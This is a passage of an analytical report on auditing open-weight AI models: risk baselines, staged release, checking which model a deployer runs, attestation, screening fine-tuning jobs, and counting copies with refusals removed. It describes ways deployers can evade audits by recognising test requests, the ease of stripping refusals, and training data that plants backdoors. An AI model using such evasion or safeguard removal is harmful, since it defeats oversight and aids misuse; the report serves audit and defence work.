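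Companies can also use each other's releases to justify weaker protection. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. If a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, such a company may weaken its own.

### Fixed baselines and absolute thresholds

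The objection applies to a baseline that moves with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, from a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023. Its review of developers' safety policies found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. In the table above, the fourth release adds 8 points against the post-AI baseline and 32 against the pre-AI baseline.

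An auditor can compare a model with existing alternatives and with a fixed baseline, and can also report how far the risk is from an absolute threshold. The fixed baseline shows how far total risk has risen, and the threshold shows whether that total is acceptable. Better defences can keep the risk down even as capability scores rise, so an auditor who uses a fixed baseline should also describe current defences.

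The case is harder when another developer's model has already crossed the threshold. Withholding a second, equally capable model would prevent little additional harm, and its developer can fairly say so. But the auditor should report both that the second model adds little and that the threshold has already been crossed. Officials and network defenders need to know the latter whether or not the second model is released.

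### Why open release may need a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Suppose 100 people capable of causing harm try to misuse a hosted model, and the provider stops 80 of them. If they run the same model on their own machines, all 100 can proceed, so the same capability leads to five times as many successes. The hosted model's safety advantage is smaller if the provider's controls are poor.

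Open release also leaves less room for error. Suppose a score of 50 would be unacceptable, the audit has a margin of error of five points, and better tools might raise the score by another eight points after release. The provider of a closed model could release it at 45 and restrict access if the score rose. The developer of an open-weight model could release it only at 37 or below, because it could not restrict access later.

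Tse and colleagues set no such numbers. They recommend an overall judgement based on the model's worst-case capability, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could thus be acceptable in one year and not in another. They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported effects |
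| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting sites | Restrict or stage access, for example to vetted researchers or through an API |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for an unacceptable outcome in a particular field | Suspend release and reassess |

The yellow zone differs most from usual practice for closed models, which relies on controls that end when the developer publishes the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining measures are outside the model, such as stronger defences.

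An auditor can check whether a developer followed this procedure, but would struggle to show that the developer chose the wrong zone, because the judgement has no fixed formula. The objection about small steps applies to another part of the framework, which allows lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As that frontier advances, a model could qualify for lighter checks while being more dangerous than any model of the year before. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend justifies a different threshold.

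### Staged release and GLM-5.3

A developer can learn more about a model by widening access gradually while it still holds the weights. Thinking Machines describes a possible sequence that starts with a limited group using the model through an API, continues with monitored public access, and may end with open weights. Between API access and open weights, the developer can let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. This allows more misuse than ordinary API access, but the developer can still watch for misuse and block the users responsible.

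Each stage of access provides different evidence. Vetted security researchers can find out what the model can do and start repairing the software flaws it finds. Their use reveals little about how criminals would use it, because the developer chose them for being trustworthy. Monitored public access reveals more about criminal use, although the people a developer most wants to observe may wait for the weights.

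Z.ai used a short version of this approach for GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, it announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights so it could test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Selected security partners got access first, and the weights followed in late August. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their most capable hacking models, and this requirement has no set end date (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

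The model card says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so this later training accounts for the whole rise on ExploitBench from 24.4 to 54.4. That suggests GLM-5.2's weights, already public, could have been trained to hack far better than its scores indicated, at least by someone with resources like Z.ai's.

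Tse and colleagues present the release as a practical example of staged access, though Z.ai helped write their framework. During the delay, the chosen partners had a head start and Z.ai could still have cancelled the release. But the model card contains only capability scores and no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what the partners found, what Z.ai changed, or whether any finding would have stopped the release.

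For the two weeks to work as a test, Z.ai would have needed to decide beforehand which results would lead it to keep the weights private. An auditor could then have compared the results with those conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should open an advanced model, and observed that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Thinking Machines has promised to publish conditions for stopping a staged release, but had not settled them when it released Inkling.

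## Auditing an organisation that runs the model

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. Large models need expensive hardware, so it is often easier to send requests to a company that already runs one. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Ventor-QTest* that the developer's guide for Kimi K2 gives 16 data-centre chips as the smallest set-up for long inputs.

The company that runs the model, its deployer, decides which files to load, which filters to switch on and what to record. An audit of the released version covers none of those decisions, but an auditor can check them directly if the deployer cooperates.

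### What a cooperating deployer can show

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published separate auditing guidelines for each role in supplying an AI service. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* covers companies that run models and connect them to other services. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* covers those that train or fine-tune models and distribute them, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* covers those that build products on top. A deployer may well have more than one of these roles.

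| Question | What the guidelines ask for | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running? | Hash checks at least once a year and whenever the model changes hands; signature checks every time the deployer loads it from storage | A modified copy can carry a valid signature from whoever modified it |
| Which filters are on? | Filters on inputs and outputs that follow the organisation's policies and the law, with regular red-teaming | The organisation's policy may be weak |
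| Who can change them? | Documented approval by people in named roles before a model goes live; a way to detect unauthorised changes | An administrator may be able to bypass the approval step |
| What does the deployer log? | Inputs and outputs, with time, customer and version; limits on who can read or alter the logs | Some traffic may never pass through the logged service |
| How does it handle incidents? | A response plan, regular exercises, breach notices and a record of past incidents | A harmful answer may not count as a "security incident" |

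Most of these controls concern procedures. A deployer could satisfy the filter control with a filter that misses half the harmful texts, so the auditor also has to measure the filter's error rates.

The auditor also needs to know whether the filter stays on. One way to check is to send texts that it should block, at random times and from ordinary customer accounts. If the deployer switches the filter off 5% of the time, 60 such probes have a 95% chance of catching at least one gap (1 − 0.95^60). The guidelines also ask deployers to log which outputs they changed or rejected, so the auditor can look for days with normal traffic and no rejections and ask the deployer to explain them.

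Logging everything conflicts with customers' privacy. The Cloud Security Alliance wants deployers to log the content of requests, but it also tells auditors to check that logs leave out customers' sensitive data unless the service needs it. A deployer may have good reasons to delete content after a few days, but doing so leaves an auditor with less evidence about what happened last month.

### Comparing the files

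The simplest way to confirm that a deployer runs the audited model is to visit, compute the hashes of the model files on a server, and compare them with the hashes in the audit record. At a reading speed of one gigabyte per second, hashing a model of 1.5 terabytes, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would add only 25 minutes to the visit.

A hash match shows that the right files are on that disk. The auditor has to assume that the server loads those files and nothing else to conclude that customers get their answers from them. A deployer could keep a clean copy on the disk and run a different one. It could also load a small fine-tuned add-on alongside the original weights, which would change the model's behaviour without changing any of the hashes.

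An auditor can make this harder by choosing the server at random, inspecting the start-up commands and having the deployer restart the service from the checked files, but the deployer can still switch back the next day.

Hashes can also fail to match for an innocent reason, such as compression. If the deployer compressed the model and kept the settings, the auditor can ask the deployer to repeat the process and check whether it produces the same file. A copy compressed by someone else seldom comes with the records needed for this check.

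### Testing the answers

An auditor can also compare the service's answers with those of the audited weights. Customers can run such tests without the deployer's help, an advantage that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) stresses. The best-known version comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, and works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts.
2. Collect around ten answers to each from the service, and ten from a trusted copy of the audited model with the same settings.
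3. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times, to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

The test measures the distance between the two sets as

distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Two answers are similar if they have the same words in the same positions. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between sets as within them, so the distance between the sets should be close to zero.

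With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its output, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar.

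*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test, in which the auditor sends the service each question only once. The auditor scores the answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted model, then ranks that score among the scores of 100 answers from the trusted model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The questions can be ordinary ones from real users, which makes the test harder for a dishonest deployer to recognise.

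Zhu and colleagues found that their test reliably detected a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, harmful or harmless, within the first pass through the data. It missed most 8-bit versions, but that may matter little for safety, since Kaya's 8-bit copies gave harmful answers at almost the same overall rates as the originals.

Identifying a model is cheaper than checking for small changes. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 96 services to answer questions such as "Name a sound" in one word, and matched the answers to profiles of 94 known models. Ninety-two services matched the model they claimed to run, and one that claimed to run Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4. The exercise cost $7.20. However, this method finds only the nearest known model, so a copy of Llama with its refusals removed would probably still be identified as Llama.

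An honest deployer can fail these tests because different serving software, or a standing instruction that the deployer adds to every request, can change the model's answers. Parikh cites AgentProv, a study in which such an instruction led the test by Gao and colleagues to reject honest models 67% of the time and the test by Zhu and colleagues to do so 53% of the time. A cooperating deployer can prevent this by giving the auditor its instructions and settings, so that the trusted copy runs under the same conditions. Without that help, the auditor cannot tell from a difference in the answers what changed or whether anyone intended it.

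A dishonest deployer can pass, sometimes easily. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. When only one answer in five came from the 8-bit version, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Wu and colleagues describe a more serious evasion, in which the deployer guesses which requests come from an auditor:

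- a request that looks like a test goes to the audited model;
- any other request goes to the substitute.

If the deployer can always guess which questions come from the auditor, no number of questions will expose the substitute model. Keeping the questions secret helps only until the deployer learns to recognise them. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a deployer who knew how it worked.

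A rarely used substitute model can go undetected even if the organisation switches to it at random. If 1% of requests go to the substitute, an auditor who sends 100 ordinary questions has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never reaching it. If the auditor does reach it, one or two odd answers among the rest would be hard to notice.

Auditors can run much stronger tests if the deployer shares more than the model's text. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that requires the random seed used to choose the model's words and reliably detects a wrongly configured model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Another version uses the model's internal activity and can detect minor compression errors from as little as one token. Deployers can also prove mathematically that a model ran correctly, but this is slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes per proof and handles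 models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

Whichever test auditors use, they have to say how specific the match is. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends separate results for the exact version, the variant and the model family. A customer who knows only that a service runs "some kind of Llama" can conclude very little about whether the model's refusals are intact.

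### Attestation by secure hardware

Some recent processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. This makes attestation possible, meaning hardware-backed proof that a particular program or model is running on a particular machine:

1. The protected area loads the serving program and the weights, and computes a hash of each.
2. The chip signs those hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
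3. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the hashes against those of the audited files.
4. Customers connect directly to the protected area, so their answers come from the software that the auditor checked.

If the deployer also runs its filter inside the protected area, the proof can cover the filter too. This has a large advantage over the other methods, because customers can repeat the check themselves as often as they like instead of relying on an auditor's earlier visit.

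Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed down a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
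| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

The last row would matter most to a busy service, and a loss of 3% seems acceptable. But the leading open-weight models run on many chips at once, and a test on a single chip does not measure the loss from protecting the traffic between them.

The method replaces trust in the deployer with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false statements, and a deployer that owns its machines has plenty of unsupervised time to try. Attestation also covers only what has been hashed. If the signed list includes the serving program but not the weights, that program could load any model. Outsiders also have to be able to inspect the serving program, because a matching hash doesn't show what the program does. Cai and colleagues regard adoption as the main obstacle, since deployers need suitable hardware and have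 to offer the proof voluntarily.

### The copy on another machine

Even perfect attestation shows only what one machine is running at one time, not whether the same organisation is running another copy elsewhere. A deployer could serve the audited model, with its filters on, to most customers while running a copy with refusals removed on rented servers for a few others. No check on the first service would reveal the second.

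More advanced proofs have the same limit. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a proof that a stated model, with its stated settings and hidden instructions, produced a particular answer to a particular request. A customer could use it to check every answer they receive, but would learn nothing about the answers given to anyone else.

Anyone can download an open-weight model again in an afternoon, so an auditor has no chain of custody to inspect. An auditor could at least try to track who has copies of a closed model's weights, because few people have them and the developer wants to keep it that way.

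Business records can narrow the gap somewhat. If a deployer billed its customers for 10 billion tokens last month but the attested machines logged only 8 billion, the other 2 billion came from somewhere else, and the auditor can ask where. Invoices for rented servers may reveal machines the deployer did not mention. But these checks work only if the second service leaves a trace in the accounts, and a copy used internally or paid for through another company might not. An audit opinion should therefore name the service and machines it covers, and avoid saying that the organisation "uses only" the audited model.

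### When harmless changes weaken refusals

A deployer can also lose a safeguard by accident. The best-known early evidence is a 2023 report by Qi, Zeng and colleagues that fine-tuning could damage a model's safety training even when the user did not intend it. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, this could happen with ordinary, widely used and harmless training data.

Later experiments also suggest that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety controls. RepNoise, one of the finished-model defences described earlier, lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that some of its false alarms about harmless fine-tuning jobs were partly justified, because the jobs had accidentally weakened the model. This evidence is less direct than a repeat of the 2023 experiment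 on current models would be, and it does not show how often the problem occurs in 2026.

The effects of fine-tuning are also hard to confine to one subject. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on 1,000 programming examples, then asked it to continue Wikipedia passages that had nothing to do with programming. After 42 training steps, their test distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time. A deployer who trains a model on insurance claims, for example, therefore cannot assume that its behaviour on other subjects is unchanged.

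The deployer therefore has to repeat the refusal tests on the copy it intends to run, however harmless the training data look. It also has to repeat them after compressing the model, which can weaken refusals too, and after changing the filter or standing instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for independent audits after significant changes, including retraining and new uses, but it leaves organisations to define most of the triggers themselves, and a deployer could define them so narrowly that no change ever triggers an audit.

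Calling in an outside auditor after every small change would be impractical, but a short automatic test would not. Suppose the audited version answers 1% of the harmful requests in a defined pool. After each change, the deployer sends 300 requests from that pool and stops the release if it gets eight or more harmful answers. If the requests are independent, this rule has

- about a 1% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 1%;
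- about a 98% chance of raising the alarm if the rate has risen to 5%.

A deployer that changes its model every week would still have more than a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should respond to a first alarm with a larger test before abandoning the change. The auditor can review the test, choose the pool and check the records once or twice a year, and run the full set of tests only for new weights.

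### Companies that fine-tune models for others

Some companies fine-tune models for customers. The customer uploads training examples, and the company trains the model and usually runs it afterwards. These companies have less control than the developer of a closed model, because customers can take the same open weights elsewhere. But they can see far more than the developer of a downloaded model, because they hold the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model.

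Reading the training data is not enough, because each example may look harmless while the whole set creates a backdoor or trains the model to answer encoded harmful requests. Ordinary safety tests may miss both.

Egler and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, as the auditor. It could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run safety tests adapted to whatever it suspected, and then it rated the risk from 0 to 10. The researchers used eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, all on closed OpenAI models, and ran 20 audits of each job with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs in which the agent flagged the job, depending on how many false alarms the host would accept.

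| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions to both models, adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 56.2%. That is a good start against attacks that basic content filters had missed, but the figure is fragile. The researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless jobs with each set of tools, so a 1% rate means about one false alarm. When they allowed none, detection with all the tools fell to 6.2%. Five harmless jobs are also far too few to represent what real customers upload.

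Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms for a large host. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were harmful, the agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag 999 harmless ones. Human reviewers could probably handle that number, but automatic bans would mostly punish innocent customers. An attacker who can open new accounts may also keep trying. If each harmful job has a 56.2% chance of being detected, independently of the others, there is an 82% chance that at least one of three will get through.

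An auditor could test a host by submitting a mixture of harmful and harmless jobs under ordinary customer names and counting how many the host stops. If it stopped 28 of 50 harmful jobs, its true detection rate on such jobs would probably lie between 42% and 69%. The auditor should also find out whether customers can download the finished weights. If they can, the host loses control of those weights once a customer downloads them, much as the developer lost control of the original model when it released the weights.

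A host's checks matter most for the largest models, because few people can fine-tune those on their own machines. Someone who wants to remove the safety controls from a small model can avoid a host's checks by doing it on their own machine.

### Three kinds of deployer

A hospital that wants to prove to its patients and insurers that it runs a model safely will open its logs, let the auditor question its staff and probably pay for attestation. The auditor can then report that the audited files were running on named machines, that the filter blocked a measured share of harmful texts, and that only certain people could change the files or the filter. For a deployer like this, the remaining risk is mostly that something changes after the visit, and automatic tests and repeated attestation can reduce much of that risk.

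A careless deployer might have fine-tuned the model on customer-service transcripts without repeating the refusal tests, or switched off a slow filter during a busy weekend and forgotten to turn it back on. An audit may well achieve more here than at the hospital, because there is more to find and the deployer has no reason to hide it. This kind of deployer may also be fairly common. Besides the four services that did not match their claimed model, Parikh found 18 that did match but still answered differently from others offering the same model. Settings such as whether the model reasons before answering explain some of these differences, and the differences need not be unsafe. Still, they suggest that unnoticed variation is a more common problem than substitution.

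Careless organisations seldom ask for audits, but their customers and insurers can require them by contract. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop, distinguishes reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions, from deliberate misuse. It recommends that product safety rules address both.

An audit does little to constrain a deployer that removes safeguards on purpose. If the deployer advertises a model without refusals, it makes no safety claim for an auditor to test. If it pretends to run the audited version, outsiders may catch it by testing the model's answers, unless it recognises the testers. If it agrees to an inspection, it can show inspectors a machine with the safeguards intact and hide the one without them. Partnership on AI suggests that deliberate misuse may call for measures outside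 the model, such as stronger protection against biological weapons.

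## Tracking modified copies after release

Deployers often run a copy of a model that someone else has modified and uploaded. The refusal rate an audit measured on the released version does not apply to that copy. A worst-case capability result still applies if whoever modified the copy stayed within the auditor's budget, but the copy may be much less dangerous than that worst case.

Almost nobody audits these copies before people use them. Toh and Jain note that no mechanism exists for doing so, and the cost makes one unlikely. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. Auditing them all would cost more than $1 billion at $300,000 each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' range for the lowest level of audit. The makers are unlikely to pay, since about 61% of them had published only one such model and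 many users choose these models because they no longer refuse requests.

### Counting the copies

The main published counts draw on Hugging Face but measure different things. The table compares figures from 10a Labs, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer.

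| Source | Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Published September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories collected in a study of models with altered safeguards |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 | Models, repackaged copies, merges and training datasets, found by keyword and by following prolific accounts |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 | Models listed as "abliterated", meaning that someone edited the weights to stop refusals |
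| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" |

Counting tags misses anyone who removed safeguards without saying so and includes anyone whose attempt failed. 10a Labs searched more widely, but about two-thirds of its total consists of compressed copies of other models, averaging 2.4 per original. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 search results and rejected 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

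Subtracting one row from another therefore doesn't give a growth rate. 10a Labs' monthly figures are a better guide. People published about 89 original models a month until November 2025, when a free tool that automates the removal came into use. After that, they published about 338 a month.

### Testing the copies

In May 2026 the Financial Times (FT) published tests it had run with Alice, an AI safety company. The full article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reports that the FT used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without special hardware. The modified model then answered questions on dangerous subjects that the original had refused. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 also produced harmful answers, including some about chemical attacks and stealing card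 details.

The article does not report an overall compliance rate or whether experts checked the answers. It shows that people without much expertise can now remove a model's refusals, but not how much the modified model would help a criminal.

Alice had published a larger test a month earlier, in which it removed the refusals from six models and sent each 110 dangerous prompts (Orr, 2026, *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*). The modified copies complied with 96% to 100% of the prompts, which the original models had consistently refused. Models with stronger safety training did not seem to resist any better. Alice sells protection against AI misuse, so it has an interest in the result, but the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism found much the same. It tested two publicly available modified copies, which complied with 89% and 100% of its harmful requests, according to CTC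 Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point.

Modified copies do not always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a compliance rate of 74.1% from Sokhansanj's tests of modified models. The removal of safety controls may have worked less well in some of those models, so an auditor should test a copy's behaviour rather than rely on its label.

Google told the Financial Times that removing refusals is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". A person close to Meta said the company assesses what its models can do before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk, unless it finds sufficient mitigations. The article does not say whether Meta removes the models' refusals before assessing them.

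### Availability and actual harm

The maker of the removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. These figures don't measure how often the models are used for crime. One person may download many models, or the same model many times, and may do nothing harmful with any of them. Some users are researchers or security staff who need a model that will discuss attacks.

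10a Labs came somewhat closer to measuring use by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to a model with its safeguards removed. It classified 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for writing malware. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes. The classification describes what each application is designed to do, not whether it works or whether anyone has used it to cause harm.

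The evidence of harm is clearest for image models, because people already use modified copies to make child sexual abuse material. There is much less evidence for text models. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths, but those figures cover all AI tools and do not separate modified copies from ordinary chatbots.

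The lack of recorded cases is only weak reassurance, however. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, points out in CTC Sentinel that nobody monitors a model on a private machine. Investigators may learn about such a model only if they seize the computer it runs on. Hadley agrees with sceptics that terrorists tend to prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, but argues that a modified open-weight model fits that description well.

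### Tracing a copy to its parent

If an auditor finds a backdoor in a model, the people running copies of it need to know, but many of them may not know where their copy came from. Researchers have developed several ways to trace a copy's origin.

#### Watermarks

A developer can build a watermark into the weights before release, for example by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. Anyone who knows the question and answer can later ask a suspected copy the question, and the right answer suggests that the copy came from the marked model.

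Tse and colleagues warn that people can strip or circumvent labelling mechanisms built into weights by fine-tuning the model, editing the weights or changing how the model runs. Because a watermark's detection rate depends on what the copy's maker did, a single accuracy figure is not enough. The developer should report the detection rate after each common kind of change, along with the false alarm rate on unrelated models. Even with a high detection rate, a missing watermark would not prove that a copy came from another model.

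#### Inferring the parent

The simplest approach is to read what uploaders write. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, used the descriptions, tags and names of 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories to work out which models came from which. They checked the method on 417 repositories, using GPT-5 as the judge. About 94% of the parent links the method found were correct, and it found about 94% of the links that existed. It did worse on models with no parent, correctly identifying only 69% of them. It also depends on honest descriptions, so someone who wants to hide a copy's origin can leave the parent out.

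Other tools compare the models themselves. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested one tool from Cisco that compares weights and another from the company VAIL that compares behaviour on fixed inputs. Each tool scores how similar two models are. The researchers applied both to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen weights and some from Meta's Llama weights. For each Nemotron model, they measured what share of the most similar models belonged to the Qwen family.

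| Documented origin of the weights | Qwen share, comparing weights | Qwen share, comparing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tools put the groups in the right order, but the behavioural tool also rated NVIDIA's own models as more similar to Qwen than would be expected by chance. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may have made some of its models behave like Qwen without inheriting any weights.

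These figures are averages over groups, so they do not give an error rate for a single copy. Even for models built from Qwen, most of the closest matches were not Qwen models. Chang and colleagues, who work for the two companies that made the tools, treat similarity as evidence of descent, not proof.

#### Testing for a shared origin

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) addresses the narrower question of whether two models started training from separate sets of random weights. The test compares the models' weights and produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a similarity at least this strong if the models were unrelated. The p-values are exact if the models' design and training meet certain assumptions.

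Whoever makes a copy can break those assumptions by rearranging the model, so the paper also includes a more robust test that matches the models' internal activity. This test doesn't give exact p-values, but in the paper's experiments it reliably distinguished related models from unrelated ones, even after someone had retrained single layers from scratch. It could also identify which parts of one Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one. Neither test would detect a model trained only on another model's answers, because that model would have started from its own random weights.

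An auditor without a suspected copy's weights can compare its answers with those of its supposed parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often the two give the same output, then compares this with the match rate for models known to be unrelated. Suppose unrelated models match the parent on 15% of prompts. If a suspect matches on 40 of 200 prompts, the p-value is about 3.4%. At that threshold, a search through 2.14 million repositories would produce roughly 70,000 false matches. With 60 matches, the p-value falls below one in ten million, and the same search would probably produce no false matches.

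The calculation relies on choosing good comparison models. If the unrelated models are too different from the suspect model, ordinary similarity between models trained on the same kind of text may look like descent. Heavy fine-tuning can cause the opposite error by reducing the matches until a real copy looks unrelated.

A third type of test, from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), uses the order in which the original model was trained on its data. It checks whether the suspect model shows traces of that order, which an independently trained model should not. The test can work from a model's output alone, but one version then needs a lot of text and another requires retraining several models. Developers may refuse to disclose their training data, but the paper suggests they could reveal only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles.

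### How use restrictions disappear

Tracing would be less necessary if every copy included its parent model's terms and warnings. Some developers restrict how their models may be used, for example by banning surveillance or the creation of malware. Anyone who modifies such a model and uploads it again must repeat those restrictions on the new page. Xu and colleagues measured how often people do so.

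They started with 1,916 models that had visible restrictions and no parent of their own, then followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps. Each step is one modification, such as fine-tuning or compression. The share of models that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps:

share remaining after h steps = 0.5^(h / 1.31)

By this formula, 59% would still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

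Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public records which terms applied to a model. Outsiders could do so for 38% of models one step from the source and 9% of those seven steps away, though the share rose above half at some steps in between. Among Python software packages, licence restrictions also weakened over the first two steps but then levelled off, which suggests that openness alone does not cause the loss. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a model's weights carry no such record.

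The findings come from one site in October 2025 and concern what people can see, not what the law requires. A restriction may still apply after its notice has disappeared, and one that is still visible may have little force. For example, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that the widely used Apache 2.0 licence grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for a separate policy limiting use.

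Even fewer restrictions reach the products that people build with the models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. An auditor's warnings would probably be lost just as often if they appeared only on the original model's page.

### What hosting platforms can do

A hosting platform has the files, so it can check a copy before anyone downloads it. It could run a short refusal test on each new upload and compare the result with the parent model's. 10a Labs counted roughly 900 to 1,100 uploads a month in early 2026 among the models it was tracking. Testing that many would be manageable if most are small, but the platform would have to test many more to find those uploads, and the largest models are expensive to run. Many harmless models would also fail because their developers never trained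 them to refuse anything.

Labels are an easier way to track modified copies. Many uploaders already label their models as uncensored because it attracts users, though they might stop if the label led to removal. Kang (2026) found in *Policy or Community?* that community norms shape individual creators' sense of responsibility more than formal policies do, so a label may work best if creators see a benefit in using it.

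Xu and colleagues simulated different platform rules for terms of use. Letting copies inherit their parents' terms had no effect when the platform enforced it for fewer than half of the models with missing terms, partly because many families of models had no terms to inherit. Requiring every model to declare its terms worked better. With 75% enforcement, the share of models with clear terms fell below a fifth after about 20 steps on average, rather than seven, although the simulations ranged from eight to more than 30.

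Platforms can also remove models. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but the removal of a model's refusals does not by itself show that the model was designed for either purpose. In early October 2026, the company took down a modified copy of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that other modified models from the same account were still available, along with models that other people had marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one.

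Removing an original often leaves its repackaged copies in place. 10a Labs found that three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, so action against those accounts would affect far more of the supply than action against individual makers. It would also affect legitimate users, because one of the three had published more than 26,000 models and only 6% of them had their safeguards removed.

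A platform could learn more from regular sample audits, for example by drawing 300 modified copies at random each quarter and testing them fully. If 30 had lost their refusals and their uploaders hadn't disclosed it, the share among all modified copies on the platform would probably be between 7% and 14%. Sampling copies in proportion to their downloads would better represent what people receive. Hugging Face could publish the results without deciding what to ban, and deployers could see which kinds of copy to avoid.

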